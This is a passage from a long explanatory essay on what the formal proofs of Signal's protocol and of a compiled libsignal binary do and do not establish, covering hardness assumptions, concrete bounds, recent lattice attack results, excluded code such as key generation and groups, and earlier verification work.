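Short or predictable messages cause a different problem. If Alice answers a question with "yes" or "no," the attacker can write down both words without seeing any ciphertext. The claim that the attacker cannot derive the message is then false, even though the encryption hides which one she sent. Researchers therefore prove the stronger property that the attacker cannot distinguish a run in which she sends "yes" from one in which she sends "no." The simpler definition makes more sense for SK, because nobody can write down a long random key in advance.

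A symbolic theorem contains no probabilities. The model represents a 256-bit authentication tag and an 8-bit one by the same term, and rules out forging either. In practice, an attacker who guesses an 8-bit tag succeeds once in 256 attempts on average. The theorem therefore can't help an engineer choose the length of a key or tag, or decide how many failed messages an app should tolerate.

### Why symbolic proofs are still useful

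Symbolic proofs are still useful despite these omissions, because protocols can fail without anyone breaking a primitive, as Dolev and Yao's example did. The designers may overlook an order of events, or a program may keep a key too long. Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) used ProVerif, a symbolic tool, to analyze Signal's Double Ratchet and found three attacks that weakened or broke forward secrecy. They confirmed two of them in the main implementation and found the third in the specification. Signal's developers fixed all three.

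The attacks are good evidence for the method because Signal was already one of the most closely studied protocols. Other researchers had published several handwritten security proofs and several computer-aided analyses. As far as Cheval and colleagues know, nobody had found an attack on Signal's forward secrecy before. A model that ignores the internal details of ciphers lets researchers consider more combinations of thefts, delays and repeated messages.

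Symbolic attacks also carry over to real systems more reliably than symbolic proofs do. Each rule in the list corresponds to something a computer can do, such as splitting a message or decrypting with a known key. An attack found in a faithful model of the protocol is therefore usually real, although it may require a theft that is hard to carry out. A symbolic proof may not rule out every real attack, because a real attacker is not limited to the rules in the list.

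Researchers call a theorem that closes this gap a computational soundness result. Martín Abadi and Phillip Rogaway proved the first one in 2000, for an attacker who only eavesdrops and for messages built with symmetric encryption. They showed that if two such messages look the same to the symbolic attacker, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the corresponding bit strings with more than a negligible advantage. The result requires a strong form of encryption and excludes key cycles, in which a key directly or indirectly encrypts itself.

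Others later proved similar results for active attackers, covering certain kinds of public-key encryption and digital signatures. These results require the encryption to remain secure even if the attacker can get other ciphertexts decrypted. Such results are harder to prove for operations with more algebraic structure. For exclusive-or, which combines two strings bit by bit, researchers have proved that some general soundness results against active attackers are impossible.

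Each soundness result covers particular primitives under particular conditions, and no general theorem converts every symbolic proof into a computational one. A protocol such as Signal's combines Diffie–Hellman, a KEM, signatures and long chains of key derivation, so it would need a result that covers all of them together.

Users don't need a theorem that treats the cryptography as perfect for properties that DeepMind's team also proved computationally. The handshake theorem about a future quantum attacker is still useful because the computational proofs cover only classical attackers. It shows that breaking the elliptic curve later is not enough to recover SK if everything else behaves ideally. It gives no bound on what a quantum attacker could achieve against the real KEM and key derivation function.

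## Theorems that rest on hardness assumptions

A proof that every efficient algorithm fails against Signal's key exchange would also show that P is not equal to NP, which is still unproven. In the computational model, researchers prove the weaker result that anyone who could break the protocol could also break one of its primitives, such as the elliptic curve or the cipher AES. If decades of attempts to break the primitives have failed, an attack on the protocol is unlikely too. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced this kind of argument in the early 1980s.

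### Games and reductions

In a security game, such as guessing which of two messages Alice's app encrypted, the attacker can be any program that finishes in a realistic time. Researchers can't examine all such programs, so they write one program, called a reduction, that works with any of them. The reduction runs the attacker's program inside a simulated game and uses the attacker's guesses to break a primitive.

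The forward secrecy example from the symbolic model also works here, with a chain key c of 256 random bits. The thief now proposes two messages, and Alice's app encrypts one of them under the message key MK. The thief records the ciphertext, later copies the next chain key CK_next, and guesses which message Alice sent.

The proof compares this real game with an altered one, in which two unrelated random strings replace MK and CK_next. If the thief's program guesses correctly more often in the real game, the reduction can use it to tell the output of the key derivation function from random strings. The reduction takes two strings of unknown origin, uses them as MK and CK_next in a simulated game, and lets the thief's program guess. It outputs "derived" if the guess is right and "random" otherwise. Its advantage equals the difference between the thief's success rates in the two games. ε_KDF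 denotes the largest advantage that any realistic program has at this task.

In the altered game the stolen CK_next has nothing to do with MK, so it doesn't help the thief. The thief has to break the cipher under a fresh random key. If ε_enc is the largest advantage that any realistic program has at that, then

```
Adv(thief) ≤ ε_KDF + ε_enc
```

For the 1,000th message in a chain, the proof has to replace the derived keys 1,000 times, once for each step from the first chain key, so the bound is 1,000·ε_KDF + ε_enc.

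A proof about a whole protocol replaces one value after another in this way and adds a term to the bound each time. This is harder when the attacker can steal keys, because the reduction has to supply a key that fits everything the attacker has seen. The reduction doesn't have the private keys in the problem it has to solve, so it often has to guess in advance which keys the attacker won't steal. It aborts if the guess is wrong, which weakens the bound.

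### The assumption for each primitive

EconoTimes does not list the assumptions behind the computational theorems. The exact statements are in the Lean development that Chaudhuri and colleagues published. The table gives the assumptions cryptographers usually make about the primitives Signal uses, and DeepMind's versions may be stronger or weaker.

| Primitive | In Signal | Usual assumption |
|---|---|---|
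| Key exchange | Diffie–Hellman on Curve25519 | Someone who has only aG and bG cannot compute abG. The "gap" version requires this even if they can ask, for any two public keys, whether a given point is the correct shared point. |
| Key encapsulation | Kyber, standardized as ML-KEM | Someone who has the public key and a ciphertext cannot tell the secret inside from a random string, even if they can have other ciphertexts opened. |
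| Signatures | XEdDSA | Someone who can obtain signatures on messages of their choice cannot sign a new message. |
| Key derivation | HKDF and HMAC, with SHA-256 | Someone who does not know the secret input cannot tell the output from a random string. |
| Encryption | AES-256 in CBC mode | Someone who can have texts of their choice encrypted cannot tell which of two equally long texts a ciphertext contains. |
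| Message authentication | HMAC with SHA-256 | Someone who can obtain tags on messages of their choice cannot make a valid tag for a new message. |

The extra powers in these definitions correspond to things an attacker can do on the network. Bob's app uses the same signed prekey with many senders. An attacker can send it a first message with specially chosen keys, and whether it replies tells the attacker if a guessed point is correct. The gap version allows the attacker to make such checks. The attacker can also send Bob's app any KEM ciphertext, so a proof normally requires a KEM that stays secure even when the attacker can have other ciphertexts decrypted.

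AES in CBC mode keeps a message secret but does not stop anyone from changing the ciphertext. A computational proof of authentication therefore has to use the assumption about HMAC, and it would fail for a program that left out the HMAC tag.

Every game also starts with keys drawn at random, whereas EconoTimes reports that the paper excludes key generation.

### Idealized hash functions

The key exchange assumption is only that an attacker cannot compute the point abG. The attacker might still know half of the point's bits, but SK has to look completely random. Many proofs close this gap by treating the key derivation function as a random oracle, an imaginary function that anyone can query and that returns a fresh random string for every new input. An attacker then learns nothing about SK unless it queries the oracle on the right input. That input contains the shared points, so the reduction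 can read the solution to the Diffie–Hellman problem from the attacker's query.

No real function behaves like a random oracle. SHA-256, for example, is a short public program whose output follows from its input. Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed in 1998 that some schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Their examples were artificial, and most cryptographers accept proofs with random oracles as good evidence of security. But such a proof does not show that the protocol is secure whenever SHA-256 meets the assumption in the table.

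EconoTimes does not specify whether DeepMind's theorems idealize any function in this way. Idealizing a hash function is more awkward for a compiled program than for a protocol on paper, because the program contains the instructions that compute SHA-256. A proof with a random oracle must at some step replace those instructions with the ideal function.

Researchers also have to be careful when they write assumptions about fixed functions in Lean. For example, the premise "no short program prints two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash" is false. There are more 33-byte inputs than 32-byte outputs, so two inputs must share a hash, and a short program that prints them exists even though nobody knows how to write it. Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion from that premise. A safer theorem states the reduction explicitly, so that if a particular attacker breaks the protocol, then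 a particular program finds a collision. A reader can then ask whether anyone could have such an attacker.

### Assumptions in earlier proofs

Cohn-Gordon and colleagues proved their result about the older Signal protocol under the gap Diffie–Hellman assumption and treated the key derivation functions as random oracles. In *The Double Ratchet*, Joël Alwen, Sandro Coretti and Yevgeniy Dodis (2019) showed how to avoid random oracles by splitting the protocol into components and requiring a demanding property that a real function could have. The function that updates the root key must produce random-looking output if either of its two inputs is secret and random.

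Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Charlie Jacomme, Franziskus Kiefer and Rolfe Schmidt analyzed PQXDH in 2024 with the tools ProVerif and CryptoVerif and found that it needed a further assumption. The usual assumption about KEMs allows ciphertexts for two different public keys to contain the same secret. Suppose an attacker has stolen the private half of one of Bob's post-quantum prekeys, and Alice's app uses that prekey. With some KEMs, the attacker could recover the secret from her ciphertext and encrypt it for another of Bob's prekeys, one they have not stolen. Both apps would compute the same SK, but Bob's app would treat the session as protected by the second prekey, which Alice's app never used.

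The attack does not work with Kyber because Kyber mixes a hash of the public key into the secret. Bhargavan and colleagues defined the missing property, called binding, and proved that Kyber has it. An attacker could not have exploited the problem in Signal's app, but a proof that assumed only the usual property of the KEM would have had a gap.

Rune Fiedler and Felix Günther later gave a handwritten proof for PQXDH in *Security Analysis of Signal's PQXDH Handshake*. Their proof also requires a binding property, and it covers both classical and quantum attackers. Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues introduced the Triple Ratchet in a 2025 paper and proved it secure with a purpose-built KEM called Katana. Signal's deployed version uses ML-KEM instead, so that proof does not apply to it directly.

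These proofs cover separate parts of the protocol and use somewhat different definitions. DeepMind's theorems cover PQXDH together with the Triple Ratchet, so their premises must be sufficient for both. A reader should check the Lean files to see whether the theorems assume a binding property or prove it from the definition of ML-KEM.

### From a bound to a number

Computational theorems are either asymptotic or concrete. An asymptotic theorem states that the attacker's advantage becomes negligible as the key length n grows, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c. A concrete theorem gives a formula for the advantage at a fixed key length. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues stated their theorem asymptotically, while Fiedler and Günther published a concrete bound.

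Asymptotic security definitions don't suit a compiled program well, because its keys are always 32 bytes long. At a fixed length, even trying every key takes a constant number of steps, which counts as efficient under an asymptotic definition. A theorem about the program therefore has to give a concrete bound, or apply to a more general description of the protocol that the program matches at one key length. The press accounts give no numerical bound for DeepMind's theorems.

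A simplified textbook calculation, not taken from DeepMind's work, shows what a concrete bound can look like. Suppose the attacker chooses which of N public keys to attack in a handshake. The reduction has to place aG and bG, from the problem it wants to solve, at two positions among the N keys, and hope that the attacker chooses that pair. It is right about once in N² attempts, so the bound is

```
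Adv ≤ N² · ε_DH
```

The standard classical attack on Curve25519 succeeds after T steps with a probability of roughly T²/2^252. If that is the best possible, an attacker who can afford 2^80 steps has ε_DH of about 2^−92. The bound then depends heavily on the number of keys:

| Public keys in the game | Bound on the attacker's advantage |
|---|---|
| 2^20, about a million | 2^−52 |
| 2^30, about a billion | 2^−32 |
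| 2^46, about 70 trillion | 1, so the theorem excludes nothing |

No known attack gains this much from a larger number of keys. The loss comes from the guessing in the proof, and cryptographers work hard on reductions that guess less. Still, two theorems with the same assumptions can give very different guarantees for a service with many users, even if headlines call both "secure".

Concrete bounds also help in choosing a tag length. HMAC with SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, but libsignal sends only the first eight as the tag. If HMAC's output looks random, an attacker who sends Bob's app q forged messages has a chance of at most about q/2^64 that the app accepts one. For a million attempts, that is about one in 18 trillion. The attacker has to test each guess by sending it to the app, because only someone with the key can tell whether a tag is right. Eight bytes are therefore enough for a tag,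 although an eight-byte encryption key would be far too short.

### Why the theorems cover only classical attackers

In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that would compute a from a·G quickly on a large enough quantum computer. If a theorem covers attackers with quantum computers, its premise that Diffie–Hellman is hard is false, and the theorem shows nothing. DeepMind's computational theorems avoid this problem by covering only classical attackers.

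The KEM was designed to resist quantum computers, so a computational theorem about the handshake could rely on it alone, as Fiedler and Günther's result shows. However, dropping the elliptic-curve assumption from a proof about classical attackers is not enough. Some reductions save the attacker's state and run the attacker again from it, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. A quantum attacker can also query a random oracle on many inputs in superposition, and a reduction that tries to read the query may disturb it. Researchers have found ways around both problems, but they still have to work through the proof again.

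In DeepMind's work, the protection of traffic recorded today against future quantum computers depends on the symbolic theorem about handshake secrecy. That theorem models the KEM as perfect, so a faster quantum attack on ML-KEM would not falsify its premises or change any number in it. Readers would have to judge for themselves whether a perfect KEM is still a fair description of ML-KEM.

The classical theorems are less affected by attacks on ML-KEM. SK also depends on the Diffie–Hellman points, so a proof against classical attackers may be able to rely on the curve's hardness assumption alone. In that case, the theorem's guarantee would still hold even if ML-KEM were completely broken.

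### Lattices after November 2026

ML-KEM relies on the hardness of Module Learning With Errors. In this problem, the attacker has to find the unknowns in a system of linear equations after a small random error has been added to each result. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough. To keep keys short, ML-KEM builds the equations from polynomials with n = 256 coefficients each, which gives them a regular structure. The secret consists of k such polynomials, where k, called the rank, is two, three or four depending on the security level. Mathematicians also describe the problem as a search in a lattice, a regular grid of points.

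On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published papers in which its unreleased Claude models attack this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of cryptographers some of whom had received the results two weeks earlier, published an assessment the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time of the new quantum algorithm as

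```
n^(poly(k) · log n)
```

where poly(k) stands for a polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential function. The textbook assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem, therefore still stands. But if engineers made ML-KEM stronger by increasing n, its security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

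The formula doesn't show how many steps the attack would take at ML-KEM's actual size. With n = 256 and an exponent of exactly log₂ n = 8, it would give 2^64 steps, which is alarmingly few, but the true exponent is much larger because of the rank and the constants that the formula leaves out. CIRG used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate how many operations it needs. Even for the smallest version of ML-KEM, and with assumptions that favor the attacker, it found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks, which are already far out of reach, need vastly fewer operations.

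Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes an MIT cryptographer who says the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth." In its own tests, Anthropic also could not turn the method into a practical threat to widely deployed schemes. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) concludes that the work only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two standards. That is fair for the sizes in use, but it understates the theoretical change. Cryptographers had mostly treated structured lattices as equally hard to break as unstructured ones, which is now known to be wrong for quantum computers when n is large enough.

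Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, lists Signal among the services that use ML-KEM and finds no reason to believe the attack weakens them in practice. He advises operators to change nothing for now, because a rushed replacement is more likely to expose data than the attack is. But he wants experts to reassess the strength of the standard key sizes, which he expects to take weeks or months. NIST, the US standards agency, had made no statement when he wrote on 1 December.

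Signal is in a fairly good position because its handshake uses the version of Kyber with the highest available rank, k = 4. ML-KEM's levels differ in k, while n stays at 256, and the new algorithm becomes much slower as k grows. CIRG recommends the highest level that each application can support. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and PQXDH is already a hybrid.

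CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, though it is unclear whether this will make real systems easier to break. Signal could switch to a different KEM, but that would not protect handshakes an attacker has already recorded.

This is not a reason to return to elliptic curves alone, because a quantum computer could break them with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others have joined the US National Security Agency in urging companies to move quickly.

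DeepMind's computational theorems assume classical attackers, and Anthropic found no better classical method against any mainstream lattice system. This is useful evidence because AI models can now make many more attempts to refute a hardness assumption than people could. A failure to refute an assumption is stronger evidence when more effort went into the attempt. CIRG has asked AI laboratories to publish what they attempted, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.

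### The Exponential Time Hypothesis, RSA and elliptic curves

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is more directly connected to classical attacks on lattices. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses, grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. CIRG mentions that others have since used the refutation to build classical attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time. It doesn't estimate how much computation these attacks would need against ML-KEM.

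Cryptographers assume that the particular problems underlying Signal's primitives are hard for randomly chosen keys. They do not derive this from the hypothesis, which was about the hardest formulas. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also does not automatically give a faster attack on Curve25519. Someone could translate the search for a private key into a 3-SAT formula, but the formula would need far more than 252 variables to describe the arithmetic on the curve. An algorithm that is somewhat faster than exponential in this larger number of variables can still be much slower than the standard attack, which takes about 2^126 steps.

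The year's RSA factoring records are even less relevant to Signal's assumptions. PostQuantum.com (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that two researchers working with AI agents raised the public record from 829 to 862 bits and then to 896 bits in September. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors. The Signal protocol does not use RSA, and the factoring methods exploit properties of whole numbers that have no known counterpart on Curve25519.

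The records show how quickly AI agents can speed up a known attack, but making the standard attack on Curve25519 a thousand times faster would remove only about 10 of the curve's 126 bits of security. A computer performing 10^21 steps per second would need about 2.7 billion years for 2^126 steps, or 2.7 million years after a thousandfold improvement. A serious threat from classical computers would therefore require a new mathematical idea. CIRG's statement mentions no such idea for elliptic curves, but this is weak evidence because the group was assessing results about lattices.

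## The program that was verified and the code left out

A theorem about machine code applies to one file. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, that file is a 64-bit ARM Linux program built from libsignal 0.105.4 and spqr with the ordinary Rust compiler. Signal changes libsignal often. Said and Morio's study, which appeared two months before DeepMind's paper, cites version 0.88.1, 17 minor versions earlier. The next version will compile to a different file, and the theorems won't apply to it until someone reruns the proofs. Many of the old proofs may still work where the instructions stay the same.

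### The harness

A library is a collection of functions for other programs to call, so it cannot run on its own. The researchers therefore verified libsignal as part of the harness, a small command-line program. EconoTimes describes its scope as setting up one-to-one sessions and exchanging messages.

libsignal has a few functions for these tasks. One takes the public keys that Alice's app downloaded for Bob and starts a session. Another encrypts a message. Two more decrypt messages, one for the first messages of a session, which also carry handshake data, and one for the rest. EconoTimes does not list the harness's commands or the format of its inputs, but a program with this scope has to run the code behind all four functions.

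libsignal has no database, so the program calling these functions has to supply the current session for every message and store the new one afterwards. It also supplies the private keys, the other party's address, the time and a source of random numbers. On a phone, Signal's app and the operating system provide all of this, but a test program can use much simpler code. The theorems need premises about these inputs because encryption cannot be secure for every session a program might load. For instance, anyone could guess a stored chain key that was all zeros.

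Chaudhuri and colleagues use "unmodified code" to mean the library, since no Signal user runs the harness. Wrapping the library in a small program like the harness is a sensible way to get a fixed file with clear inputs and outputs, but the theorems cover only what the harness does with the library. If the harness never uses some option of a function, a bug in the instructions for that option cannot make a theorem false.

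libsignal also contains code for group membership, usernames, backups and sealed sender, a feature that hides the sender's name from Signal's server. None of the properties that EconoTimes lists concerns these features. Bugs in such code can be serious. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) describes flaws in hpke-rs, a library on which libsignal's signal-crypto component depends. The two worst were broken forward secrecy and the reuse of a nonce, a number that a cipher must use only once with each key. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen, which maintains hpke-rs, but it reports that Cryspen eventually merged its fixes, so the flaws were probably real. PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet do not need the encryption standard that hpke-rs implements. It is not known whether the harness's binary contains any of that library.

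### From protocol steps to machine instructions

Kohli and Chaudhuri describe the proofs as reaching "down to machine instructions." Such proofs must connect security properties, which are about sessions and messages, to a processor's registers and memory. The usual method is a refinement proof, which shows that a program does only what a simpler description allows. The press accounts do not explain how DeepMind's theorems make the connection, but the exact definitions are in the paper's section on binary-level guarantees and in the Lean files.

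The researcher first describes the protocol as an abstract machine. Its state σ contains the root key, the chain keys and so on, and its commands start a session, encrypt a message or decrypt one. The next step is to define a relation R(s, σ), which holds when the program's memory s represents the state σ. For example, R might require that the 32 bytes at a certain place in memory equal the chain key in σ. The main proof then establishes the following for every command and every input x:

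```
If    R(s, σ) holds,
and   the program, run from s on input x, finishes in s′ with output y,
then  the protocol, run from σ on input x, can reach some σ′ with output y,
and   R(s′, σ′) holds.
```

If R holds at the start, induction on the number of commands shows that it always holds. The protocol could therefore have produced any series of outputs that the binary produces. An attacker who sees only the outputs learns nothing from the binary that the protocol would not have revealed, so a theorem about the protocol also applies to the binary.

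"Every input" includes messages an attacker has deliberately malformed. If such a message made the program write past the end of a buffer and overwrite a chain key, R would no longer hold and the proof would fail. A refinement proof therefore rules out many memory errors without a separate theorem about them.

Details of the statement can weaken the result considerably. If the abstract protocol allows any value in an unused header field, a program that puts the chain key there gives the attacker the key and still satisfies all four lines. For confidentiality, the description has to determine every byte of output, except random values that it treats explicitly. The four lines also don't cover a command that never finishes. A program that crashed on a malformed message would satisfy them, which would fit Ganglani's remark that DeepMind's proofs do not address crashes.

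Forward secrecy raises a harder problem, because a copy of the old chain key may remain in unused memory after Alice's app has moved to the next one. R can still hold, since it describes only where the current key is. The leftover copy doesn't affect the proof if a theft in the theorem gives the attacker σ, but if it gives the attacker all of s, the researchers have to prove that the program erases its old keys. Published accounts mention an attacker who copies a party's entire state, which could mean either σ or s, so readers need to check the theorem's definition of theft to know whether it covers old keys left in a stolen phone's memory.

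The two bugs the researchers restored provide some evidence that the link is sound. If no program could satisfy the premises of the theorems in that test, nobody could have proved that the buggy versions violated those theorems.

### Where the proof stops inside the cryptography

That AES is secure is a hardness assumption, but that a given set of instructions computes AES is a claim about code, which could be proved. VPNLab's editorial team reports that the proofs assume the building blocks "are sound," and EconoTimes mentions stated assumptions about the primitives. Either description could refer to the primitives' security alone or also to the correctness of their code, so these accounts don't establish whether DeepMind's agents proved the primitives' instructions correct or assumed they were.

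Wherever the program calls a cryptographic primitive, a refinement proof needs a fact about what that primitive returns. For the HMAC routine, the fact is that it returns the HMAC of its input. The agents could have proved this by following the routine's instructions and comparing the result with a formal definition of HMAC and SHA-256, or the researchers could have made it a premise of the theorem. A reader can find out which by looking for such a premise in the Lean files.

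If the proof assumes that the routine is correct, a bug in the routine would make that assumption false, and the theorem would no longer apply to the program. Such bugs occur even in carefully written code. In 2022 the cryptographer Nicky Mouha reported a buffer overflow in the SHA-3 code published by the algorithm's designers. The flaw was in the code rather than the algorithm, and Python and PHP had adopted the same code.

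Proving this kind of code correct is practical. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs for SHA-3 and ML-KEM in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. People write a formal version of the published standard in Lean, and the tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. Proofs, some written by AI agents, then show that the translated code matches the formal standard. But these proofs cover SymCrypt, which is not part of libsignal.

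Another project is closer to Signal. Bhargavan (2026) reports in *Software Verification in Lean* that the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO announced Signal Shot at a workshop in Paris in April. At the same workshop, the physicist Max Tegmark presented the foundation's work on curve25519-dalek, the Rust library that does Signal's elliptic-curve arithmetic. A public map of the library shows each function's dependencies and verification status.

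Such a result concerns the Rust source code, so it could not fill a gap in DeepMind's theorems by itself. Someone would also have to prove that the compiled instructions compute the same function as the source.

### Key generation

EconoTimes and VPNLab both list key generation among the exclusions. A proof can assume that a key is random, but no proof about a program can show that a phone's operating system supplies unpredictable bits. Inspecting the bits can't show this either, since every string of 32 bytes is equally likely.

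The assumption that keys are random has failed in practice. From 2006 to 2008, a change to Debian's version of the cryptographic library OpenSSL left the process number, which was at most 32,768, as almost the only source of randomness for new keys. An attacker could generate all the possible keys of a given type in advance and compare them with a victim's public key. If Bob's identity key came from such a generator, finding his private key would take about 2^15 attempts instead of the roughly 2^126 steps of the standard attack on Curve25519. The theorems about the protocol would still be true, but they would not apply to Bob's key because their premise about random keys would be false.

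The exclusion might also cover ordinary code that researchers could verify, such as code that turns random bytes into a Curve25519 private key by setting five bits to fixed values, or code that computes the matching public key. EconoTimes does not specify how far the exclusion extends. Bob's app creates his identity key and prekeys in advance, but it makes new ratchet keys throughout a conversation. If the exclusion covers generating ratchet keys, post-compromise security depends directly on the excluded code, because recovery requires an unpredictable new key.

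### Groups and linked devices

Group chats need different code. In a group of 50, Alice's app would have to encrypt every message 49 times if it used only one-to-one sessions. Instead, it creates a sender key, made up of a chain key and a signing key, and uses the one-to-one sessions to send the other members what they need to read and check her messages. It then encrypts each group message once, and the server passes copies to everyone.

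DeepMind's theorems could help show that the sender key reaches the other members safely, but not that the group chat is secure afterwards. The chain key changes with every message, so old messages can stay secret after a theft. But replies from other members add no fresh Diffie–Hellman secret to Alice's chain. A thief who copies her chain key can read her later group messages until her app creates a new sender key, even if all her one-to-one sessions have recovered. A thief who copies Bob's phone gets the chain keys of all 49 other members. VPNLab reports that the researchers leave groups for future work, which will need its own definition of post-compromise security.

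Linked devices multiply the number of sessions. Suppose Alice has a phone and a laptop, and Bob has a phone, a tablet and a laptop. When Alice writes to Bob from her phone, the app encrypts the message for each of his three devices and for her own laptop. The message is confidential only if all four sessions are secure.

The sessions also recover separately. If Bob's laptop stays closed for three weeks, it sends nothing and contributes no new key. A thief who copied its session state beforehand could read everything Alice sends to it in those weeks, even though the session with Bob's phone has already recovered. Alice sends the same text to both devices, so the phone's recovery does not protect her messages. A theorem about one device per person does not cover this case.

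### The Android and iOS apps

The researchers expect their results to carry over to apps with unchanged protocol code. This is reasonable for the library, although each app needs a version compiled separately for its operating system. But unchanged protocol code does not guarantee that the results hold for the whole app, because libsignal depends on the app to give it the right inputs.

Storage is one example. If an app restored an old copy of its session database, or encrypted two messages at the same time from the same stored session, libsignal would derive the same message key twice. Signal's apps also derive the starting value for AES from that key, so if the first 16 bytes of the two messages matched, the first 16 bytes of their ciphertexts would match too. Each call to libsignal would have followed the protocol. The fault would be in the app, which has to provide the latest session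 and prevent simultaneous use.

The app also decides whether to accept a contact's identity key, which the theorems assume is genuine. Signal's automatic key verification helps with this decision. Hess (2026) explains in *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats* that three auditors check whether the system is run honestly. Trail of Bits, a security company, runs one of them and wrote that auditor's software from scratch, so a bug in Signal's own code is less likely to recur there. Automatic key verification also adds code that users have to trust, on their phones and on several servers.

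Other weaknesses come from what an app does besides encrypting messages. In September 2026, VPNLab reported that delivery receipts in WhatsApp and Signal let anyone who has a user's number work out that person's daily routine. Theorems about the content or origin of messages don't rule this out.

An app can even run the verified code and deliberately keep a copy of every message. Said and Morio cite a Guardian report on 2025 photographs that showed a member of President Trump's cabinet using an imitation of Signal. The app came from TeleMessage, which archived its customers' chats. Someone who wants the theorems' protection needs to know that their phone runs Signal's own app and which version of libsignal it contains.

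Verifying a complete app would be a much larger job. VPNLab reports that Google called the method computationally demanding. It also quotes Chaudhuri as saying there is "a long distance to go" before the method scales to all software.

### WhatsApp

The theorems establish properties of a file made from Signal's code. They do not cover separate programs that are meant to follow the same protocol, which might keep an old key, skip a check or misread a message. WhatsApp, for example, finished adopting the Signal protocol in 2016, but its programmers maintain their own software.

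Some coverage missed this distinction. In the passage Schneier quotes, Wired called the work further validation of the cryptography that protects Signal, Google Messages and WhatsApp, which is defensible as a statement about the design they share. 9to5Mac wrongly claimed in a headline that the analysis proves WhatsApp's encryption secure. VPNLab notes that DeepMind's blog names Signal and Google Messages, and concludes that the proof adds nothing new about WhatsApp.

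WhatsApp users can learn more from research on the protocol's design. *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) lists WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger among the services that use the Double Ratchet. A flaw in the Double Ratchet's specification could affect them all. But a proof that the specification is sound helps WhatsApp users only if WhatsApp's code follows the specification.

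Said and Morio approach this problem by monitoring the apps. A monitor generally records what a program does while it runs and compares each step with a model that researchers have analyzed. This works on software people use, including programs that nobody has verified. However, a monitor can find departures from the model only in the runs it observes, so it will miss a bug that appears only after a message nobody sent during the test. DeepMind's proofs cover all inputs that meet their premises, but they apply to a program that only researchers run.

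### The claim to be first

Chaudhuri and colleagues claim to be first only for proofs about "the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation." VPNLab's paraphrase of DeepMind's blog makes the broader claim that nobody, with or without AI, had ever formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol. The paraphrase omits the condition that the code be unmodified, and it requires the protocol, rather than the implementation, to be widely used.

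Taken literally, the broader claim is false. In 2013 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues published miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. In 2019 Jonathan Protzenko and colleagues published a verified implementation of the Signal protocol. Both teams wrote new programs for the purpose, so neither result contradicts the paper's narrower claim.

Parts of Signal's own code had also been formally analyzed. In October 2025, Cryspen announced that the analysis of the post-quantum ratchet covered its implementation as well as its design. The ratchet is one component, whereas DeepMind's theorems concern whole conversations.

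Proofs about compiled programs predate DeepMind's work. In 2013, researchers extended the proofs about seL4, an operating system kernel, to its binary. Leip (2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 Linux program in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 11 days before DeepMind's announcement. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind to cover such a program from start to finish. Neither project proved the security of a cryptographic protocol.

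The closest earlier work is *CryptoBap* (2023), which presents a tool for verifying the machine code of cryptographic protocols. The tool works in the opposite direction from a refinement proof, exploring the paths through a binary, treating cryptographic routines as ideal operations, and extracting a model of the protocol. ProVerif and CryptoVerif then check the model for secrecy and authentication. The case studies include TinySSH, a small program for secure remote login, and WireGuard, a popular VPN protocol. *CryptoBap* builds on a long tradition, and its references include Jean Goubault-Larrecq and Fabrice Parrennes's 2005 paper on analyzing protocols in real C code and Jan Jürjens's 2009 study of Jessie, a Java implementation of TLS's predecessor.

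WireGuard is widely deployed, so *CryptoBap* is another counterexample to the blog's claim as VPNLab reports it. Whether it also contradicts the paper depends on which WireGuard program the researchers analyzed and whether they changed it for the analysis. DeepMind's result goes further by covering post-compromise security. Lean's kernel also checks DeepMind's proofs, whereas *CryptoBap* passes a model from one tool to the next. The claim to be first is easiest to defend if limited to libsignal and this combination of properties.

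## The model of the processor and the role of the compiler

The Rust compiler translates libsignal's source code into machine code, which on a 64-bit ARM processor consists of four-byte instructions. Antipov reports that the proofs cover about 560 kilobytes of this code, or 140,000 instructions. Proving a theorem about machine code requires a formal semantics, which defines what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory.

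### One instruction

The number 0x8B020020 is the instruction to add the contents of registers X1 and X2 and put the result in X0. Programmers write it as ADD X0, X1, X2. If s is the state of the machine before the instruction and s′ the state afterwards, its semantics is:

```
X0 in s′              =  (X1 in s + X2 in s) mod 2^64
PC in s′              =  PC in s + 4
everything else in s′ =  the same as in s
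```

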